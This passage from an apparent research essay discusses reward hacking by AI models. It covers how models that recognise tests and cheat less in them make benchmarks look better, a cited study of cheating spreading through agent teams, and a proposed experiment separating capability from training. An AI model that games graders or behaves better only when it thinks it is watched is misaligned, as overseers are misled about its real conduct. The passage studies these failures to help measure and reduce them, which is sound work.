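This could distort a benchmark. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of ordinary runs but only 7% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured cheating rate will be about 20%. If it recognises nine in ten, the rate will be about 10%, and the model will seem to have improved even though it cheats just as often in ordinary runs.

Training choices change the rate at which models cheat in tests by a large factor. Nobody has yet shown that they change behaviour outside tests by as much, and whether they do is most uncertain for the models that are best at recognising a test.

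Reward hacking can also spread between agents in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no teammates' work visible, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A developer that tests agents only singly could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

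### Separating capability from training

Public comparisons cannot show whether capability or training explains the differences between models, because both change from one model to the next. A developer could separate the two by training models of several sizes with the same remedies, then repeating the series with different remedies. One series might use only final checks, another RLHF on varied prompts, and a third MONA or GRAFT.

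The researchers would need to adjust the tasks so that each model could honestly solve about half of those it was given. Otherwise the larger models would cheat less simply because they could solve more of the tasks honestly. Every series should also include some work by teams, and the researchers should record how much damage each cheat could have done as well as how often models cheated.

To deal with models that recognise tests, the researchers could replay real jobs from the company's use, with users' permission, and compare the models' behaviour when the same jobs are labelled as a benchmark. They could also give copies of each model opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 study. A remedy would pass if cheating stayed rare at every size, with or without the label and whatever the model believed about its grader. If the rate of cheating rose with size in every series, capability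 would be the problem, and improving the kinds of training tried so far would only postpone that problem.

Outside researchers cannot run most of this experiment, because only the developers have the intermediate models and the records of real use.
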